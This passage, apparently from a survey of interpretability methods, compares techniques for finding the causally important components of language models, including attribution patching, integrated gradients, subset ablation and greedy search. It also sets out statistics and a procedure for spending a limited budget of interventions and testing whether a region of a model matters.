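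The choice of method affected which components were in the circuit more than the choice of task did. The circuits two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one). The circuits from one method, integrated gradients, for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

To test whether such circuits describe a task, Li and Subramani selected the top 10% of units for each of 1,000 prompts and kept the units that appeared in at least half of these lists. They zeroed this shared set and compared the damage with that from zeroing other tasks' sets.

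| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit in the shared set, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Same, relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost to the task's own set, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Same, relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific but varied between prompts, and sparse features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, including 14 MLP layers and one attention sink.

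A random baseline wouldn't have revealed this. For five of the six tasks, removing the shared heads and MLP layers did clearly more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type, but components that every task needs will also pass that test. Measuring the damage to other tasks shows whether the top-ranked components are the mechanism for one behaviour or are needed for nearly everything the model does.

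### Several circuits can fit equally well

Even the same method can select different circuits for one task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a task where a model reads a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and has to continue with "D". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed set. For each of five Pythia models, they searched for a circuit three times per set by patching connections and removing those with little effect, which gave 75 circuits in total.

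The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but so did circuits from repeated searches within one frequency band. Connections found for one band also helped with the others. In the four models above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands did not disrupt the copying either. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to use separate components for two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

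This affects how we should count a ranking's mistakes. *IBCircuit* (2026), for example, tests a method for finding components that carry the information needed for an answer, and scores it by how well the selected components match published circuits in GPT-2 small. The method scored higher than its rivals on the name task but lower than search by patching on the "greater-than" task. If several circuits work equally well, however, a component outside the published circuit isn't necessarily a false positive, and a published component that the method misses may have a working substitute.

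Makou and colleagues also found that a lenient test can hide differences between circuits. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even those the method rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections.

### Does a causal ranking show where to edit?

Some researchers look for important components so they can change what a model knows. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) compared the layers where restoring activations recovered a fact with the layers where editing the weights best replaced it. The restoration results barely predicted which layers were best to edit. An edit can succeed in a layer that the model doesn't normally use for the fact, because it adds a new signal that later layers respond to.

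Restoring an activation and rewriting a weight are different interventions, so this doesn't refute the original causal measurements. Li and Subramani also caution that if many tasks share a causally important MLP layer, editing its weights may damage all of them. They expect the problem to be smaller for interventions on a single direction in activation space.

### How the heuristics compare

The table combines these comparisons with the evidence on each heuristic from earlier sections. Compute figures are for one prompt or one pair of prompts unless stated otherwise. The last row covers the trained mask, which learns its ranking from many pairs of prompts.

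| Heuristic | What it reads | Cost | Typical false positives | Typical false negatives | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size | Length or largest entry of an activation | One forward pass | Huge activations that barely vary between prompts | Small activations that later layers amplify | Good evidence that it is unreliable alone |
| Direct contribution | Output in the direction of the answer | One or two forward passes | Late components that others can replace | Early components that act through later ones | Poor match with patching in two reward models, but only six response pairs |
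| Attribution patching | Change in activation times gradient | Two forward passes, one backward | Steep slopes that soon level off | Saturated attention and effects that cancel | Strong for heads and features, weaker for whole layers; failed in one robot model |
| Joint integrated gradients | Average gradient as all components change together | About five to ten passes in each direction | Components with high scores because of interactions | Components whose interactions cancel | Strong for circuits, weaker for single effects |
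| Relevance patching | Change in activation times an adjusted gradient | Two forward passes, one backward | Depend on the rules chosen for each architecture | Depend on the same rules | Good in GPT-2, weaker in the largest model tested |
| Selectivity or decodability | Link between activity and a label | Forward passes on many labelled examples | Information that later layers ignore | Information that only a group carries | Mixed, and mostly from small networks |
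| Response to small changes | Slope of the output near the current activation | One backward pass | Steep slopes that soon level off | Flat regions with a jump further away | Good evidence that it misses large effects |
| Manifold shape | Arrangement of average activations | Forward passes on many labelled examples | Shapes inherited from the data or a related concept | Variables that the model stores along a single line | A few detailed cases; no direct comparison with attribution |
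| Layer geometry | Curvature, dimension or change in direction | Forward passes | Large changes that don't affect the answer | Small changes that later layers amplify | Weak to moderate for change in direction; almost untested for curvature and dimension |
| Trained mask | Output when many components are partly replaced | Training on many pairs of prompts (5,000 steps in one set of tests) | Components that help only once opposing ones are gone | Components that work against the answer | Best CPR on the main benchmark; not a measure of single effects |

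## How should a limited number of interventions be spent?

No ranking is reliable enough for researchers to test only its top entries. They also have to use some of their interventions on low-ranked components to estimate how many of those are important.

### A budget of 180 interventions

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 candidate sites, of which 400 look regular (perhaps because their activations lie on smooth curves), and can afford 180 interventions. An equal split would look like this:

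| Sites tested | Number | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attribution scores | 60 | Which likely candidates really matter? |
| Random regular sites | 60 | What share of the 400 regular sites matter? |
| Random other sites | 60 | What share of the other 600 matter? |

The researcher has to decide beforehand the smallest effect that will count, such as a change of 0.1 in the logit difference. If a randomly drawn site is also in the top 60, its result counts for both groups.

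Suppose none of the 60 random regular sites has an effect that large. If 5% of regular sites mattered, 60 random draws would miss all of them with a probability of about

0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046

So the researcher can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of the regular sites matter, or about 20 of the 400. The limit drops to 18 after correcting for the fact that no site is drawn twice. Twenty sites could still be most of a mechanism, since the published name-task circuit in GPT-2 small has only 26 heads.

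Comparing regular sites with other sites takes more tests. If 3 of the 60 regular sites tested and 9 of the 60 others tested mattered, the best estimates would be that 20 of all 400 regular sites and 90 of all 600 others matter. But even if the true shares were equal, a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 9 would occur about one time in eight.

Random draws are also very bad at finding a rare component. Each MLP layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons. If only one neuron in a layer matters, 60 random draws from that layer have a 0.4% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires about 13,600 draws. Random tests can estimate how common important components are, but finding a rare one requires a good ranking or tests of many components at once.

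### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

Each exact test reveals a component's true effect and also how wrong its estimate was. Zhang, Zheng and Wang use those errors to correct the estimates of components they never patch. For one prompt and one MLP layer of Gemma-2-9B, their method makes 256 exact measurements:

1. Estimate the effects of all 14,336 neurons with attribution patching.
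2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and pick eight neurons at random from each. These 64 neurons are the pilot.
3. Patch the pilot neurons and subtract each estimate from the true effect to get its error.
4. Patch the 192 neurons outside the pilot with the largest estimates.
5. Use the exact effects of all 256 patched neurons, and add the median pilot error to every other estimate.

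One correction can improve thousands of estimates because errors on a single prompt often have the same sign. In about half of the cases, at least three quarters of the neurons' errors did. The median error is a better correction than the mean because a few errors are very large. For pilot errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.52, the median is 0.02, but the mean is 0.12, which would overcorrect most neurons.

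Zhang and colleagues compared this with spending the same computing time on the largest estimates and leaving the rest uncorrected. Their method's average error was 17% lower on the name task, 20% lower on subject-verb agreement and 26% lower on factual completion. In Qwen3-32B, where 256 measurements cover only 1% of a layer's neurons, it was 14% to 18% lower. The pilot has to be representative, since the error on the name task nearly doubled when they took the correction from the neurons with the largest estimates instead.

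These percentages describe errors that were already small. In a comparison on 30 groups of name-task prompts, the total error was 1.29% of the total true effect without the correction and 0.95% with it. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten strongest neurons. Adding the same number to every unpatched estimate can change their order only if researchers rank them by absolute size. The correction therefore mainly improves the estimates of thousands of weak effects, and a strong neuron with a low estimate will probably be missed unless the pilot includes it.

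Estimates of a component's effect tend to have similar errors across prompts of the same task. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on a set of calibration prompts, averaged the errors for each measured head, and added that average to the head's mean estimate on new prompts. On factual completion, this cut the error of the mean effects by 75% to 79% in two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, without any patching on the new prompts. But on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because they had measured heads where the estimates were largest, and the errors there may not be typical.

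Choosing which heads to patch requires different information from correcting the rest, as two invented heads show:

| Head | Errors on four prompts | Average error | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5, −0.5, +0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | +0.2, +0.2, +0.2, +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 |

Head A's average error is zero, so a correction doesn't help, and the head is worth patching on every new prompt. Adding 0.2 to the estimate for head B removes its error completely, so patching it would be a waste. To choose what to patch, researchers need to know the likely size of the error that remains after correction. To correct an average, they also need to know the error's sign, because a correction with the wrong sign makes the estimate worse. A correction with the right sign also makes it worse if it is more than twice as large as the error.

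Learning which heads to patch helped less consistently than correcting factual averages. With 16 patches per prompt and a projected 10,000 prompts, learning lowered the error on the name task by 12% in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B. For analyses of only 100 prompts, patching the heads with the largest estimates was always a better use of the same compute. Researchers with few prompts can also use Zhang and Wang's reliability score to choose some of the checks, since it needs no calibration prompts.

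### Testing components together

Single patches can miss backup heads and other interaction effects, so some interventions should target groups of components. For example, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) zeroed four attention heads in the first layer of a trained transformer. Zeroing them one at a time reduced accuracy on the test task from 84.3% to between 59.6% and 83.1%. Zeroing all four together reduced it to 15.1%, a drop almost twice the sum of the four separate drops. Zeroing four other heads in the same layer left accuracy at 84.7%.

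A larger joint effect doesn't always mean that components back each other up. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images that conflict with general knowledge. Removing a group of 21 heads from Qwen-VL 7B changed some of its answers, and for 85.5% of those, removing any one head wasn't enough to change the answer. But single removals did move the margin between the answers by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. If an answer leads by 3 logits and four heads each contribute 1, removing one head won't change the answer but removing all four will, even though their effects just add up.

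Accuracy can stay high even when an ablation has an effect. In *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026), GPT-2 small still ranked the right name above the wrong one on 98% of prompts after the removal of fifteen sparse features that each respond to a particular name. But ablating such features reduced the logit difference by about 0.7. Researchers should therefore measure the effect of ablating a group with a continuous quantity such as the logit difference.

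Testing neurons in groups can also save interventions. If exactly one of 14,336 neurons matters, a researcher can patch half of them, see whether the output changes, and repeat with the half that contains the neuron. That takes at most 14 patches. In a real layer, many small effects can add up to a large one and opposing effects can cancel, so this search can easily go wrong.

Kramár and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to patch many random subsets of components. A component's estimated effect is the average result of the subsets that include it minus the average result of those that don't, so each test provides some information about every component. They use the same data to put an upper confidence limit on the largest effect a ranking has missed. This limit is more useful than one on the share of important neurons when only one or two neurons matter, but it assumes that components'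 effects roughly add up.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* ablates random subsets of attention heads to find those needed for grade-school maths. It ablates each head in about the same number of tests, then fits a regression that sets most heads' estimated effects to zero. The table compares methods for choosing five of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Tests | Accuracy lost when the five heads are removed |
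|---|---|---|
| Random subsets and regression | 100 | 48.4 points |
| Each head once | 1,024 | 47.9 points |
| Greedy search | 5,120 | 55.4 points |

The subset method averaged a smaller loss, 40.6 points, over three runs. With 100 tests, it found only a third of the top five heads from the single-head ranking. But two heads cause most of the damage, so there was little reason to expect the two methods to agree on the other three.

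The regression assumes that effects add up, but random subsets can still reveal backups. Suppose heads A and B back each other up, so that only removing both has an effect. If each test removes a random half of the heads, B is missing in half of the tests that remove A. On average, A appears to have half of the pair's joint effect, whereas ablating A alone would show none. *ProxySPEX* (2025) estimates interactions explicitly, and on a history test it chose better heads to prune than an additive regression did. But for the maths heads, the additive method with 300 tests did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500, even though ProxySPEX had to search only three layers.

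Greedy search builds a group one component at a time. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) adds whichever head causes the most further damage when removed along with those already chosen. The search stops after ten heads, or once the further damage falls below 5% of the first head's effect. This accounts for interactions with heads already in the group, but if two remaining heads can each compensate for the loss of the other, removing only one does no further damage, so the search leaves both out. Testing some heads in pairs would reduce this risk.

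### Removal and recovery on the same set

A group of components can do well on an ablation test and badly on a patching test, or the reverse. Ablating the group might disrupt the model in a way that has little to do with the behaviour. Patching it might change the output even though other components could maintain the behaviour without it. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) therefore searches for heads that pass both tests.

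They gave Pythia-410M long sequences containing different numbers of two symbols and measured how the counts changed its preference between two answer words. If E is this count effect, their two scores are

removal = 1 − |E after ablation| / |E|
recovery = 1 − |E − shift caused by patching| / |E|

Patching replaces the heads' outputs with their averages under the other count, in both directions, and the two recovery scores are averaged. Suppose E is 2. If ablation reduces it to 0.5, removal is 0.75. If patching shifts the preference by 1.6, recovery is 0.8. A shift of 2.6 overshoots, so recovery is 0.7.

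The search starts with the 192 heads that have the largest direct contributions, narrows them to 48 with single-head interventions, and then greedily builds a set of up to 12 heads, using the average of removal and recovery. Across four ways of ordering the symbols, the resulting sets had 1 to 12 heads and removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the count effect. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed 2% to 7%.

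Li and colleagues selected eight heads using only symbol sequences with yes/no answers, then asked the model in ordinary language which of two states more reports supported. Ablating these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for matched random sets and 15.2 for heads selected on the language task. The heads may help produce yes/no answers without helping to weigh the reports.

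The search has two weaknesses. First, a dormant backup head could easily fail the single-head screening and never be tested jointly. Second, 17% to 31% of the additions that Li and colleagues checked made the combined score worse, so a search that stops at the first decline may miss a better set later.

### Stopping early without fooling oneself

Researchers often look at their results after each batch and stop when the answer seems clear. This makes an ordinary 95% interval invalid, because each look is another chance to stop on a fluke. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends confidence sequences instead. A confidence sequence has one interval for each possible number of tests, and the probability that all of them contain the true average is at least 95%.

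For scores between 0 and 1, a simple version extends the following distance on each side of the average after n tests:

√( ln(2/δₙ) / 2n ), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²) and δ = 0.05

The values of δₙ for all n add up to 0.05, so the total probability of an error stays within 5% however often the researcher checks the results. This requires a wider interval, which extends 0.070 on each side after 2,000 tests, compared with 0.030 for a single check planned in advance.

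A second version is much narrower when the scores vary little. For each possible average m, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against m. After each score Y, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(Y − m)

where the gambler must choose λ before seeing Y. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The researcher can therefore rule out every m for which it has reached 20. Using this version, Asiaee needed 102 tests to establish that restoring a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small recovers at least 90% of its performance on the name task. The simple version needed 1,875.

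In the budget example, the researcher can look at the result after every test and still claim the 5% limit, provided the first 60 draws all miss. The claim is invalid if the researcher restarts the count after each hit, because a run of 60 misses may well turn up eventually even when more than 5% of the sites matter.

Researchers may also want to test more sites like those where they have already found effects. A plain average of the results would then overstate how common such effects are. Asiaee corrects for this by keeping some draws fully random and weighting each result by the site's probability of selection under fully random sampling divided by its actual probability. Suppose 30% of the draws go to 100 suspicious sites and the rest are random across all 1,000 sites. Each suspicious site then has a 0.37% chance of being drawn each time, instead of 0.1%, so its result gets a weight of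 0.27. The other sites each have a 0.07% chance and a weight of 1.43.

Weighting keeps the answer valid when sampling is adaptive, but adaptive sampling didn't save tests in Asiaee's experiments on a small image classifier. Checking one claim of high fidelity took 131 tests with adaptive sampling and 64 with random sampling. Even when the goal was to show that an explanation was poor, the better adaptive method took a median of 118 tests over five runs, compared with 88 for random sampling.

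A researcher who makes separate claims about many components also needs a stricter standard for each claim. The simplest correction divides the 5% error probability by the number of components, so with 1,000 components each is tested at 0.005%.

### A short procedure

None of these statistics help if the code ablates the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that was supposed to zero one head at a time but instead zeroed part of the attention output after the model had mixed the heads together. In GPT-2 small, the program's results had a correlation of 0.057 with those of a correct ablation, and no head ranked in the top five under both methods.

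With the correct ablation, Huang used half of the prompts for a copying task to choose five heads, then tested them on the other half. Ablating one of the chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by an average of 0.412, compared with 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. But the evidence that the chosen heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak (p = 0.078), and weaker still in a larger run (p = 0.274).

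These results suggest the following procedure for testing whether a regular-looking region is empty:

1. Before testing, write down the behaviour, the output measure, the smallest effect that counts, the definition of "regular" and the stopping rule. Set aside half of the prompts.
2. Check that the code changes only the intended component, and that ablating a component already known to matter changes the output measure.
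3. Score every site with attribution patching. Divide the single-site tests among the top scores, random regular sites and random other sites.
4. Ablate the whole regular region together, then random halves of it. Repeat this after removing the strongest components outside the region, in case the region contains their backups.
5. Do the same to random sets with the same number of components in each layer.
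6. Repeat the main tests on the reserved prompts and with a second type of intervention, such as patching in the opposite direction.

The check with a known component matters because several null results can share the same flaw. In some of Kendiukhov's tests, for example, the intervention probably came too late in the model to change the score.

The random halves in step 4 can reveal sites whose effects cancel. If two sites cancel each other, ablating the whole region shows no effect, but a random half contains exactly one of them about half of the time. Twenty random halves would miss the pair only about once in a million times. More complicated combinations are harder to detect. If an effect appears only when three particular sites are missing and two others are intact, 20 random halves will miss it 53% of the time. Random halves fall well short of the standard Bushnaq and colleagues aim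 for, which covers every combination of removals.

The random sets in step 5 need real ablations. Huang could compare the five heads with 1,000 random sets without running more ablations, but only by averaging single-head effects that were already available. To measure joint effects, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated five random sets for each group of heads, matched by size and by the number of heads in each layer. Researchers can also check whether the regularity is meaningful by following *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) and repeating the analysis on a network with random weights. If the same regions look just as regular there, training didn't produce the regularity.

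New prompts and a second intervention often change the result. Munigety found that changes such as new names or wording considerably weakened the causal effects of name features, even when the features still responded. Li and colleagues compared eight replacement methods and found that the lowest removal score was 0.81 for one ordering of the symbols but 0.52 for another.

Before calling a region empty, researchers should report the behaviour, the prompts, the output measure, the interventions and the smallest effect that counted. They should report how they chose the sites, how many they tested, how many could still matter, and what the joint tests and controls showed. In the budget example, a supportable claim might be: "On 200 reserved name-task prompts, none of 60 randomly chosen regular sites changed the logit difference by 0.1 or more under resampling or patching. At 95% confidence,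 at most about 20 of the 400 regular sites have an effect that large on their own. Ablating all 400 together, or any of 20 random halves, changed the logit difference by less than 0.1, both in the intact model and with its ten strongest heads removed. Ablating random sets of the same size from the same layers changed it by 1.5 on average."
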